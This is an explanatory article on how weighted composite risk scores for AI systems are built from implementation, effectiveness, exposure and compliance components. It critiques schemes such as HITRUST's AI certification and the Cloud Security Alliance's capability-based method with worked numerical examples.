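# Weighted composite risk scores for AI systems: how they are built and whether they measure safety

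## What a composite risk score for an AI system is

A composite risk score is one number that an organisation calculates from several judgements about an AI system. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot, for example, might rate how many of its planned safeguards are in place, how well those safeguards work, how much harm the chatbot could do, and whether it complies with the law. Each rating is a component score. The company gives each component a weight, which is its fixed share of the total, then multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results to get a figure such as 68 out of 100.

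An organisation with two hundred AI systems cannot reread every assessment file each time it makes a decision, but it can quickly sort the systems by a numerical score. Someone has to choose the score's components, scale and weights, and the best-known guidance on AI risk leaves all of those choices to the organisation.

### Risk before and after controls

Composite risk scores for AI systems take their vocabulary from ordinary risk management. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Under this definition, a common mishap that delays customers by a few minutes can carry the same risk as a rare one that causes someone to lose their job.

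A control is a safeguard that should make a harm less likely or less severe, such as requiring a human to approve an AI agent's payments. *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025), a library of 42 controls from the governance-software company Credo AI, includes a control that restricts which people and processes can interact with an AI system. To put that control in place, staff write an access policy, assign permissions by role, set up authentication, log every access and schedule regular reviews. The evidence that they have done so is the policy, the configuration files, the logs and the review records.

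An organisation can have a control without benefiting from it. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged. The standard defines a control as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk", and a note to the definition adds that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume.

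Inherent risk is the risk before accounting for controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. Some schemes calculate residual risk from inherent risk and a rating of the controls. *How ARIA evaluates AI risk and compliance*, the explanatory page of an online assessment tool, describes one such scheme. A single developer made the tool, so it serves here only as an illustration. ARIA multiplies inherent risk by one minus the control rating. A system with an inherent risk of 80 out of 100 and controls rated at 0.6 has a residual risk of 80 × 0.4, or 32. If the assessor rates the same controls at 0.2, the residual risk is 64. The system's task and users are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from one person's opinion of the controls.

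### Who calculates the scores, and for what

Most people who produce composite risk scores are risk managers, security staff or compliance officers at the organisation that uses the AI. Software vendors supply tools to calculate the scores, and academic researchers have begun to publish their own scoring schemes. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents into 29 vulnerability groups and builds a composite score for them with six weights: one of 0.35, three of 0.15 and two of 0.10.

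The most routine use of a score is to decide which system to fix first. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists what organisations should do under the framework, has them prioritise the treatment of risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, and scores are a convenient way to produce a ranking. The chapter also has organisations decide whether a system's development or deployment should go ahead at all. Using a score for that decision requires cut-offs. ARIA has four bands of residual risk: approval up to 25, approval with documented controls from 26 to 50, repair before deployment from 51 to 75, and rejection or redesign above 75. The system in the example above would be approved with documented controls at a score of 32 but would need repairs before deployment at 64.

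Organizations also report scores to executives and boards. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a draft revision of the agency's guidance on technology risk, open for comment until 7 December 2026. The draft covers AI alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. It promotes combining risk information across these fields and expressing it in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare technology risks with the enterprise's other risks and divide money between them.

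Each of these decisions requires something different of the score. Sorting a repair queue requires only that the systems be in the right order. A deployment cut-off also requires the scores to be at the right level, because a scheme that scored every system twenty points too high would preserve the order but let the wrong systems through. A board comparing the risk from an AI system with the risk from a lawsuit or a supplier's bankruptcy needs a unit that all three share, and "68 out of 100" is neither an amount of money nor a probability.

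Regulators can classify AI risk without a composite score. In November 2026 the OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, which federal agencies now call "Super Intelligence". The framework suggests that banks tighten controls as the potential consequences of failure grow. It classifies each system by those consequences, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into tiers, but the OCC says it does not require banks to aggregate AI risk, so combining AI ratings into one figure is optional.

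### What NIST and ISO leave open

Both NIST and ISO address measurement. NIST's AI RMF Core divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under the measure function, organisations should choose metrics for their most significant risks first, record the risks they cannot measure, and regularly check whether their existing controls are effective. Before deployment, they should demonstrate that a system is safe and that its residual risk is within their tolerance. They may use quantitative tools, qualitative tools or both, so a company can follow the framework by rating risks "high", "medium" or "low" as well as by calculating numerical scores.

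The framework calls for organisations to document negative residual risks, which it defines as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". But it provides no common unit for different kinds of risk, such as privacy and safety, and no rule for adding them. It also leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance, the limit that residual risk must not exceed.

NIST shows this restraint because, as it acknowledges in *Framing Risk*, the field has no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. It also warns that measures can oversimplify, and that people can game them or may come to rely on them in unexpected ways. NIST is revising the framework. According to a later notice in the web edition of its *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate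 change, but these changes would not add a formula.

ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter in tone, since an organisation must meet its requirements to conform. The organisation has to assess the consequences of each risk and, where applicable, its realistic likelihood, then determine "the levels of risk" and prioritise the risks for treatment. Designated managers must approve the residual risks that the organisation accepts, and someone must monitor whether controls are effective once they are running. Repeated assessments must be able to give "consistent, valid and comparable results". That phrase probably pushes organisations towards numbers more than any other, because two figures look easier to compare than two paragraphs of prose. But organisations choose their own method. The requirements contain no scoring formula, and according to the introduction to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the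 document "avoids specific guidance on management processes".

Muhammad and colleagues accept that standards bodies left scoring out on purpose, so that organisations could fit their methods to their own business, but they still consider it a gap. They argue that without a common metric, an engineer cannot tell whether hallucination in a chatbot is more dangerous than drift in a recommender system (the gradual loss of accuracy as the world comes to differ from the training data). The complaint is fair, but a formula would let the engineer compare the two risks only if its inputs were already comparable.

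Eisenberg and colleagues report that most organisations end up developing their own internal governance practices, which combine parts of several frameworks with the organisation's particular requirements. Two companies can therefore follow the same standard and run the same AI product, yet get scores that aren't comparable. Home-made schemes also tend to contain inconsistencies. For example, ARIA publishes weights for seven families of rules, which add up to 100%, but its summary refers to eight families.

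### Putting ratings on a common scale

Component scores must have the same range and direction before they can be added together. Many begin as a choice among a few labelled levels. ARIA uses a scale from 1 (low risk or a strong control) to 5 (high risk or a weak or missing control). This scale is ordinal, which means it gives only the order of the levels. An assessor who picks 4 has judged the system worse than a 3 and better than a 5, but has not judged whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

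Averaging assumes that the steps between levels are equal, and this assumption can determine which system looks riskier. Suppose an assessor rates two possible harms for each of two systems on a scale of 1 to 5. The first system gets a 1 and a 5, which average 3. The second gets a 3 and a 4, which average 3.5, so the second looks riskier. Now suppose that level 5 covers deaths, and the assessor renumbers it as 10 to reflect how much worse they are. The order of the levels and the assessor's judgements are unchanged, but the first system now averages 5.5 and looks riskier than the second, which still averages 3.5.

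Rescaling stretches a short scale to fill a longer one. The usual rule subtracts the lowest possible rating, divides by the distance between the lowest and the highest, and multiplies by 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (rating − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

A rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 100 × 3 ÷ 4, or 75, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some people divide by the highest rating instead, which turns the same 4 into 80 and makes the lowest possible score 20 rather than 0. ARIA rates on a scale from 1 to 5 and sets its cut-offs on a scale from 0 to 100, but it has no stated rule for converting between them. A system with an overall rating of 4 would need repairs under the first conversion and be rejected under the second. Neither conversion fixes the ordinal problem, because rescaling preserves any unequal steps between ratings.

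The last adjustment is reversal. When a component measures something bad, a high value has to move the total in the unsafe direction. In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) reverse one component of their score for organisations whose employees use personal AI accounts at work. They start with the share of a governance framework's protections that an employer cannot enforce on accounts it does not own. They subtract this share from 1, so 0.75 enters the score as 0.25. They then take a weighted sum of the result and two other components, multiply it by 4 and add 1. This gives a score between 1 and 5, the same range as their five levels of governance maturity.

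Bello and Hastings also leave staff training, accountability and workplace culture out of their chain of calculations, which starts from seven families of technical controls. They consider these factors essential but discuss them only in words, because weighting them "would manufacture unsupported precision". Most home-made schemes, including the formula below, assign weights less cautiously.

### The basic formula and two invented systems

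The simplest composite is a weighted sum (other formulas exist and can give different answers). With four components it looks like this:

**S = w1·I + w2·E + w3·X + w4·C**

S is the composite score. I is control implementation, or how fully safeguards are in place across the systems they should cover. E is control effectiveness, or how well those safeguards, once in place, reduce the harm they should reduce. X is risk exposure, or how likely and severe the harm could be given what the system can do and where people use it. C is compliance status, or whether the system meets a stated list of legal or standard requirements. Every component runs from 0 to 100, and a higher value means safer. The four weights, w1 to w4, add up to 1, so S also runs from 0 to 100.

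Exposure is the component that needs reversing. If an assessor rates a system's raw exposure at 90, where 100 is the most dangerous, then X is 100 − 90, or 10. With a weight of 0.25, exposure adds 2.5 points to the system's score, rather than the 22.5 it would add without the reversal.

The running example uses two invented systems. System A, a customer-service agent, answers questions and handles refunds for a retailer. System B, a hiring screener, sorts job applications before a recruiter reads them. The weights are illustrative. No standard recommends them, and another organisation could defend different ones.

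| Component | Weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control implementation (I) | 0.30 | 95 | 70 |
| Control effectiveness (E) | 0.30 | 40 | 75 |
| Risk exposure, reversed (X) | 0.25 | 50 | 50 |
| Compliance status (C) | 0.15 | 100 | 60 |
| **Composite score (S)** | **1.00** | **68** | **65** |

System A scores 28.5 + 12 + 12.5 + 15 = 68, and System B scores 21 + 22.5 + 12.5 + 9 = 65. Both systems have a raw exposure of 50, which is still 50 after reversal, so exposure adds 12.5 points to each score and the 3-point difference comes from the other three components.

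System A's controls score 40 for effectiveness and System B's score 75, but System A's composite score is three points higher. A risk team that starts with the lowest composite score would work on System B first. If the company releases systems that score 67 or above, it will release System A, the customer-service agent, and hold back System B, the hiring screener, even though System B's safeguards work better.

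## Control implementation and control effectiveness

System A, the retailer's customer-service agent, scores 95 for control implementation (how fully its safeguards are in place) but 40 for control effectiveness (how well they reduce harm once in place). A company can score well on either measure and badly on the other.

Suppose two companies each run ten chatbots, and each chatbot would produce 100 harmful outputs a month without a filter. The first company installs a keyword filter on all ten, but the filter stops only 10% of harmful outputs, so 900 out of 1,000 still reach users. The second company installs a filter that stops 90%, but only on five chatbots, so 550 reach users. The first company scores 100 for implementation and 10 for effectiveness, while the second scores 50 and 90. If a dashboard tracked only implementation, the first company would score twice as high, although its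 users see 350 more harmful outputs every month.

When both figures are true proportions, the harm that a control prevents is their product:

share of harm prevented = implementation × effectiveness

The weak filter prevents 10% of the harm (100% × 10%), and the strong one prevents 45% (50% × 90%). If System A's and System B's scores were also proportions, A's controls would prevent 38% of the harm and B's would prevent 52.5%. The basic formula adds the two components instead of multiplying them, so a perfect control that nobody had installed would score 30 points out of 100 despite preventing no harm.

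Under NIST's guide to assessing controls, Special Publication 800-53A, assessors determine whether a control is implemented correctly, operates as intended, and produces the desired outcome. The keyword filter passes the first two tests because it runs on every chatbot and blocks every output that contains a listed word. It fails the third because most harmful outputs contain none of those words.

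Auditors often use "effectiveness" to mean something closer to whether a control runs as designed than whether it reduces risk. HITRUST, a US body that certifies organisations' information security, treats written policies and procedures as evidence of "design effectiveness", and the running and monitoring of a control as evidence of "operational effectiveness". A reported control effectiveness of 80% may therefore mean that a control usually runs as designed, even if it prevents very little.

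The distinction long predates today's AI systems. Pearson IT Certification's *Security Metrics Development and Implementation Based on NIST Directives* summarises earlier NIST guidance, which had organisations collect three types of security metric. Implementation metrics measure whether controls are in place, effectiveness and efficiency metrics measure their results, and impact metrics measure how security events affect the business. For the chatbots, these could be the share with a filter, the share of harmful outputs the filter stops, and the cost of complaints about those it misses. In December 2024, NIST replaced its 2008 edition of the guidance with *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024).

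The older advice also called for data that are easy to obtain, which probably favours measures of implementation. An administrator needs only a few minutes to list the chatbots that have a filter. To count the harmful outputs that got through, someone has to define "harmful" and read many transcripts.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks five common kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, using the chatbot filter as the example.

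| Evidence | What it shows about implementation | What it shows about effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answer | Someone says the filter is on | Nothing |
| Written policy | Management requires a filter | Nothing |
| Configuration record | The filter was on, in the systems and on the date recorded | Which outputs the settings should block |
| Sampled test | The filter ran in the sampled cases | How it handled those cases |
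| Measured reduction in harm | The filter ran on the systems measured | How much harm it prevented there |

The order holds for effectiveness but less strictly for implementation. A careful experiment on one of ten chatbots provides almost no evidence about whether the other nine have the control. A configuration record for all ten mostly settles that question, if the company's list of chatbots is complete.

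HITRUST's *Assessment Handbook* (2026) sensibly limits how outside assessors can use weaker kinds of evidence. They cannot base a score on interviews alone. Nor can they rely on a vendor's white paper alone, because a white paper describes what a product can do rather than what the customer has switched on. A new control must also have run for at least 90 days before an assessor can test it as implemented.

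Sampling can expose a large gap between a policy and what people do. In one of the handbook's examples, a company's policies require staff to document, test and approve changes to its information systems, except that the policy for network changes leaves out testing. The assessor samples ten application changes and finds that staff documented five, tested three and approved three. Of ten network changes, they documented two, tested one and approved one.

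For automated controls, HITRUST requires the tool's configuration and one example of it working. The handbook's example is remote-access software that requires a password and a code from an app. One login is reasonable evidence because the software should treat every login the same way. AI filters are less predictable. A filter that stops 30% of harmful outputs has a 30% chance of passing a single trial, and one that stops 90% has a 10% chance of failing it. An assessor could easily tell them apart with 20 trials, because the weaker filter would block about 6 harmful outputs and the stronger one about 18.

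A tester could measure how much a filter reduces harm by sending the same 200 hostile prompts to a chatbot with the filter off and then with it on. If harmful answers fell from 120 to 48, the filter would have cut them by 60%. That figure applies only to those prompts, and real attackers will try others. It also doesn't count the harmless answers the filter blocks, so a filter that blocked nearly everything would score well.

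The choice of evidence can change a composite score more than the choice of weights. Suppose an assessor accepts configuration records as evidence for both components, and so gives each system the same score for effectiveness as for implementation. System A's effectiveness score rises from 40 to 95 and its composite score from 68 to 84.5. System B's effectiveness score falls from 75 to 70 and its composite score from 65 to 63.5. System A's lead grows from 3 points to 21, even though neither system's safety has changed.

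### HITRUST's AI security certification

HITRUST's AI security certification assigns fixed values to different kinds of evidence. According to HITRUST's specification, it has up to 44 requirements, including input filtering, output filtering and restricted access to models, and addresses 13 threats, such as prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the text an AI system reads). It covers only security, so certified companies have to address privacy, ethics and transparency separately.

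The number of requirements depends on the system. Schellman's *AI Compliance Path* (2025), a guide from an audit firm that carries out these assessments, puts the minimum at 27, for a simple rule-based system. All 44 apply to a generative model trained on confidential data. The AI certification is added to one of HITRUST's general security certifications, and a company must pass both.

The fuller version scores each requirement at five levels. "Policy" covers whether a current written policy demands the control, and "procedure" whether written instructions explain how to carry it out. "Implemented" covers whether the company has applied the control to all the systems in scope. "Measured" covers whether someone monitors how well it works, and "managed" whether someone fixes the problems that the monitoring finds. Each level receives 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. Schellman gives the weights:

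score = 0.15 × policy + 0.20 × procedure + 0.40 × implemented + 0.10 × measured + 0.15 × managed

To pass, a company needs an average of at least 62 across all its AI requirements. The scores below follow from the weights.

| Control | Policy | Procedure | Implemented | Measured | Managed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully documented, mostly implemented | 100 | 100 | 75 | 0 | 0 | **65** |
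| Fully implemented, no documents or measurement | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | **40** |
| Fully implemented, measured and managed, no written policy or procedure | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | **65** |

If all of a company's controls matched the first row, the company would pass without measuring any of them. If they all matched the second row, it would fail by 22 points, even though every control was running everywhere it should.

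HITRUST gives some credit for unwritten rules that staff understand and consistently follow. In the handbook, an unwritten procedure that covers everything earns 25 for the procedure level. If an unwritten policy earns the same, the control in the second row rises from 40 to 48.75, still well below 62.

The company in the sampling example also gets 40. Under the handbook, its ratings are 100 for policy, 75 for procedure and 25 for implementation, which become 15, 15 and 10 points after weighting. A company that tests fewer than a third of its changes can therefore get the same score as one that tests, documents and approves every change but has never written the rule down. The AI certification has a very similar requirement for changes to AI models.

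Scoring the measured and managed levels is optional, but leaving them out evidently doesn't increase the weights of the other three levels. HITRUST gives an example of a requirement that needs a corrective action plan, with scores of 100 for policy, 100 for procedure and 50 for implementation. Such plans apply only to scores below 71. The published weights give a score of 55, but if the three weights were scaled up to total 100%, the score would be about 73 and the company wouldn't need a plan.

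The 75 for implementation in the table's first row is also approximate, because assessors combine the rigour of a control with the share of the requirement's elements that the company meets, then round the result into a band. In HITRUST's scoring rubric, a result from 33% to 65% earns half the points and one from 66% to 89% earns three-quarters. If a control is fully documented but unmeasured, increasing its implementation result from 65% to 66% raises the total score from 55 to 65 and takes it over the pass mark.

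The lighter version of the certification scores only the implemented level and sets the pass mark at 83, which makes it stricter about implementation. A company with excellent documents and a score of 75 for implementation on every requirement would fail the lighter version but pass the fuller one. Because both versions average scores, a company can also pass with some controls missing. With 44 requirements, it could omit 7 controls and still reach 83 in the lighter version if the other 37 were fully implemented. In the fuller version it could omit 14 if it had written policies and procedures for all 44 and fully implemented the other 30. It would probably need corrective action plans for many of the 14, and would have to show progress on them after a year to keep the certificate.

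The weights reward documenting a control more than measuring whether it works. A complete written policy earns 15 points, while the best possible measurement earns 10. A simple measure that covers every element earns only 2.5 if the people who run the control do the measuring. There is a reasonable case for rewarding documents, since a safeguard that only one engineer understands may disappear when that engineer leaves, and a customer relying on a two-year certificate wants to know that the control will still be there next year.

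Even those points depend on whether a measure exists and who reviews it, not on its results. The managed level has a similar weakness. HITRUST gives a company the highest rating for coverage of problems if its monitoring found none, so a company with careless monitoring can earn that rating as easily as one with a safe system.

The certification requires testing against attacks. As Schellman reproduces the requirement, companies must carry out security assessments, such as red teaming (simulated attacks by testers), before deploying a new model or major new infrastructure, and at least once a year. They must also take whatever measures they consider necessary in response to the results. The requirement sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed.

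### Scoring controls from software files

Assessors could rely less on documents if they scored controls from the files that engineers produce as they build and run a system. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) proposes such a scheme, with 62 controls, each tied to particular files, such as deployment settings, lists of software components or security scan reports. An assessor inspects the files and scores each control from 0 to 3, with higher scores for stronger enforcement.

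Fixed rules then convert the control scores into ratings for different attacks. The attacks and the defences against them come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Some of the controls behind a defence are mandatory, and others can substitute for one another. A defence's score is the lower of its weakest mandatory control's score and its best substitute's score. For instance, a defence with mandatory controls at 3 and 1 and substitutes at 0 and 2 scores 1. If any core defence against an attack scores 0, the attack receives the highest feasibility rating, 3, whatever the other scores. A good policy therefore cannot make up for a missing core control, whereas it can in HITRUST's average.

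Huang and colleagues tried the scheme on five open-source AI projects. They scored only 15 of the 62 controls, because public code repositories lack evidence such as records of internal reviews and incident exercises. The 15 controls relate to 54 attacks. The researchers assumed that every attack had the same impact, multiplied that impact by each attack's feasibility and added up the results, for a maximum total of 324. One demonstration project scored 0 on all 15 controls and received the maximum, while KServe, a tool for running AI models, received 198.

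The researchers then recalculated the results with up to eight of the controls raised to 3. The demonstration project's total fell to 266 and KServe's to 184, but every project still had at least one attack at the highest feasibility. They also used a solver to search for inputs that would break the rules' logic, such as a case where strengthening a control made an attack more feasible, and found none in 302 checks. This is good evidence that the formula is consistent, but nobody attacked the software, so the results don't show whether projects with lower totals are harder to attack.

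The scheme also relies on written documentation more than its description suggests. For 11 of the 15 controls, the accepted evidence includes a project's README (its introductory document) or its written security policy. An assessor can give credit for access control or incident response based partly on what developers have written about them.

That weakness showed up when a second assessor independently scored two of the projects. The two assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and were within one level in 29. Huang and colleagues found that disagreements clustered where documents described a control but no file showed that anything enforced it. The only larger disagreement was over KServe's vulnerability scanning, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. When the evidence was still ambiguous after discussion, the researchers kept the lower score.

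### When evidence is missing

Huang and colleagues give a control 0 if its evidence file is missing or does not show what it should. A control that exists but left no evidence therefore scores the same as one that does not exist. This may be harsh on a small project with good habits and few records, but it means nobody can improve a score by withholding a file.

NeuralTrust, a vendor of security software for AI agents, uses a more lenient rule. Its tool checks the settings of a company's AI systems and calculates a risk score from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. A failed check counts at 100% of its weight, a partial pass at 50% and a full pass at 0%. When the tool cannot read a setting, usually because it lacks permission, the result is "unknown" and counts at 30%.

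An unknown result therefore adds less to the risk score than a partial pass. If the total is a weighted average of the checks, an agent that fails all of them scores 100, which is "critical". If the company withdraws the tool's permission to read the settings, the same agent scores 30, or "medium", which NeuralTrust describes as a "hardening opportunity". NeuralTrust warns that an unknown result means missing data, not missing risk, and advises customers to fix the permissions. But a team whose agent would fail the checks still gets a lower risk score by leaving the permissions broken.

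A 30% penalty for unreadable checks would be fair on average if about three in ten of them would have failed. That might be realistic when permissions are missing by accident, but it is much less likely when the team that set up the agent also decides what the tool can see.

Many of the checks concern implementation, such as whether content filtering is on or whether an agent has instructions. Very short instructions get a partial pass, so length is used as a proxy for quality. An agent that fails the check for guardrails (limits on what it may do or say) can pass the next time it is checked if the customer has placed it behind NeuralTrust's own security gateway, without anyone measuring how many attacks the gateway stops.

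*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) takes the opposite approach to missing information. KYA, short for Know Your Agents, is an open-source tool that also gives riskier agents higher scores. One component of the score covers where an agent's inputs come from, which concerns exposure rather than controls. An unknown source adds more risk than a declared external one because, as Quadri puts it, "declaration is information; absence is suspicious". Developers who know that their agent reads data from outside the company can lower its score by declaring the source. They could also lower it by declaring a source they have not checked, so the rule works only if someone verifies the declarations.

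Companies can also try to remove a requirement by marking it "not applicable". If HITRUST accepts this, the requirement drops out of the average, and the company loses no points for having no evidence. HITRUST requires a written reason and keeps a list of requirements that companies can almost never exclude. The handbook describes a company that tries to skip scans for unauthorised wireless access points because its site has no wireless network. HITRUST refuses because the scans are meant to find access points that the company doesn't know about. The same reasoning applies to a company that wants to skip monitoring for unauthorised AI tools because its policy forbids them.

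## Risk exposure and compliance status

System A, the customer-service agent, and System B, the hiring screener, both have a raw risk exposure of 50 out of 100. That exposure could be calculated by several methods, some of which would give the two systems very different scores.

### Likelihood times impact

The standard method multiplies the likelihood of a harm by its impact. Suppose a refund agent handles 10,000 requests a month, pays out wrongly on 2% of them, and loses $30 each time. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.02 × $30, or $6,000 a month. A manager can compare that with the cost of preventing the wrong payouts.

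Few organisations have such figures for their AI systems, so assessors usually pick levels instead. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera et al., 2024) rated eight AI projects at an Australian research organisation using a matrix with three levels of probability and three of impact. If an assessor numbers the levels 1 to 3 and multiplies them, the only possible scores are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. A rare catastrophe (1 × 3) and a frequent nuisance (3 × 1) both score 3, although ordinal levels cannot show that the catastrophe is exactly three times as bad as the nuisance.

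Likelihood is the harder part of risk to estimate. Lee and colleagues found that teams at the start of a project may know little about how accurate their model will be. The likelihood of an attack also depends on who decides to try it. A supplier can replace the model behind an agent at any time, which may change how often the agent fails.

### The Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment

One response is to leave likelihood out and score what the system could do, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) does. The Alliance is a non-profit industry body, and a council of corporate security chiefs developed the method. Assessors start from the worst that could happen if the system makes a mistake or someone misuses it. The Alliance borrows this reasoning from industrial plant security, where threats keep changing but the potential consequences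 of a failure stay much the same.

Assessors rate four factors and multiply the ratings:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permissions × impact radius

| Factor | Low (1) | Medium (2) | High (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality: how much the organisation depends on the system | Convenience features | Affects customers or routine decisions, with workable fallbacks | Revenue, safety, security or legal duties depend on it |
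| Autonomy: how far it acts without approval | Makes recommendations that people review | Takes limited actions, with approvals or rate limits | Chains tools together, launches jobs or starts other agents |
| Access permissions: what it can read, change or run | Reads nonsensitive data | Makes targeted changes, or reads sensitive data in a segregated environment | Changes live systems or security policies, or impersonates users |
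| Impact radius: the most harm one incident could plausibly do | Isolation and easy reversal limit the damage | No published description | Damage spreads widely and is hard to reverse |

A tool that suggests marketing copy is rated 1 on all four factors, so its score is 1. The Alliance's high-risk example is an agent that can change the access rules for a company's live systems. Its ratings are 3, 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54. The white paper and the Alliance's earlier announcement, *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), both give the score as 48, but no four ratings from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. The white paper also describes a five-point scale but lists only three points, so the 48 may be left over from a draft with a longer scale.

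Multiplication spreads the scores unevenly. The maximum is 81, but a system rated medium on all four factors scores 16, about a fifth of that. Lowering any one rating from 3 to 2 cuts the score by a third, and from 2 to 1 cuts it by half. The Alliance considers this an advantage, because a company can bring its score down quickly by tightening permissions or adding approvals. But these ratings are ordinal too, so cutting the access-control agent's score from 54 to 27 would not show that its expected harm had halved.

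Very different systems can also get the same total. A critical system that only makes recommendations, has broad permissions and makes errors that stay contained could score 9 (3 × 1 × 3 × 1). So could an unimportant agent that acts alone, has read-only access and spreads its errors widely (1 × 3 × 1 × 3). The Alliance therefore has assessors keep all four ratings, and the reasons for them, alongside the total.

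The result places a system in one of three tiers, and the tier determines how much of the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix applies. The matrix has more than 240 controls in 18 areas.

- **Low risk:** a governance policy, basic data protection, access restrictions, simple checks of outputs and some human awareness of what the system is doing. A periodic management review can replace a formal audit.
- **Medium risk:** most of the matrix, including tests against attacks, thorough logging, plans for AI incidents and, where the system affects people's opportunities, regular bias audits.
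- **High risk:** every relevant control, with independent audits at least once a year, continuous monitoring, a way for people to take over and a "kill switch".

The white paper gives no numerical cut-offs between the tiers. An assessor who arrives at a score of 16 has to use the written descriptions to choose a tier, so two companies could put the same product in different tiers.

The Alliance's examples of medium risk include a shop's support chatbot that issues refunds, like System A, and a tool that screens job applicants' résumés, like System B. This supports giving the two systems the same exposure. But the paper says elsewhere that the method flags as high risk the uses that the EU's AI Act treats as high risk, including employment decisions, so System B fits both categories.

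The formula could also give the two systems different scores. System A might reasonably get 2 for every factor and score 16. System B might get the same ratings except for autonomy, where it would get a 1 because of the recruiter's review, and score 8. But if the recruiter reads only the top twenty applications, nobody has reviewed the rest. An assessor who noticed this would raise System B's autonomy rating to 2 and its score to 16.

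Criticality measures how much the organisation depends on the system. A hiring screener that wrongly rejects thousands of people can therefore get a low criticality rating if recruiters could easily go back to sorting applications by hand. The rejected applicants count only under impact radius.

### Impact, autonomy and tools

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, July 2026) presents a scheme for financial institutions that gives more weight to the tools an agent can use. Its impact rating (I) scores the greatest potential harm from a wrong output from 1 to 10. Its autonomy rating (A) runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The manager of the business line proposes the impact rating, and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign it.

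The tool score (T) adds up the agent's tools by type. A tool that only reads internal data counts for 0.5, and one that reads external data for 1. A tool that makes reversible changes counts for 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer, counts for 5. The total cannot exceed 20. The full formula is:

**R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T**

The maximum score is 38. Scores of 28.5 or more put an agent in Tier 1, the riskiest, and scores below 15.2 put it in Tier 3. A trading agent with an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13 gets 30 + 5.2 = 35.2.

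Narayanan and Nagaraj added the cap because a long list of harmless tools could otherwise outweigh everything else in the score. One of their 17 invented agents, which indexes documents, has an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 read-only tools. Its I × A and tool points add up to 2 + 30 = 32, but the cap and the weights bring its score down to 9.2, which keeps it in Tier 3.

The cap solves that problem but removes some useful information. Forty internal lookup tools reach the limit of 20, and so do four wire-transfer tools, so adding a fifth wire-transfer tool does not raise the score.

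Adding tools can also raise an agent's tier, although the paper's abstract says the number of tools alone never can. An agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 scores 12.6 without tools, and 16 internal lookup tools would bring it to 15.8, which is Tier 2. The paper's calculation shows only that tools contribute at most 8 points, too few to take an agent out of Tier 3 without points from impact or autonomy. In the paper's inventory, seven of the 17 agents would drop a tier if their tool scores were zero. That much influence may be right for tools that can move money, but it means the tool ratings deserve as much scrutiny as the impact and autonomy ratings.

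Human approval has an even larger effect. An agent with an impact of 9 and the maximum tool score gets a 35 if it acts alone. That places it in Tier 1, where it must pass tests against hostile prompts and tests of every tool's limits. If a person approves each action, the same agent gets a 13.4 and falls to Tier 3, where the only required tests before release are checks on the distribution of its outputs. The company would be relying on the approver to catch bad requests while testing the agent much less.

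Under this scheme, System B would have an impact of 5, the published benchmark for recommendations to a person who makes consequential decisions. With an autonomy of 1 and one internal lookup tool, it would score 3.2. If System A had an impact of 4, an autonomy of 4, two lookup tools and an irreversible refund tool, it would score 12. Both systems would be in Tier 3, but System A's score would be almost four times System B's. Under the Alliance's formula, System A's score was twice System B's, or equal to it if the recruiter skips most applications. The raw exposure of 50 for each system therefore depends on the choice of method as much as on the systems themselves.

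### How exposure differs from the other components

Exposure describes the system and its setting, so it can be low even without safeguards. An internal tool that tidies the layout of routine reports might have a raw exposure of 5 and no controls. After reversal, exposure would still add 95 × 0.25, or 23.75 points, to its composite score. Because a wrong dose can kill, a system that recommends drug doses would get few points for exposure even if its safeguards were excellent.

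It therefore makes more sense to use exposure to set the standard for the controls than to add it to their rating. The Alliance's tiers work this way. Narayanan and Nagaraj also keep an agent's tier, which reflects its potential harm, separate from its current status, which depends on whether it and the agents it relies on have passed their tests. In their simulation, the trading agent failed its test, and the rules blocked the six agents that depended on its output. The other ten kept running, including three in Tier 1. Those three could never have run if a high exposure score were enough to block an agent.

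Exposure can also change while the safeguards stay the same. A pilot for twenty employees might become a service for a million customers, or a supplier might add a payment tool. The Cloud Security Alliance wants companies to rescore systems when they renew a contract and after any material change.

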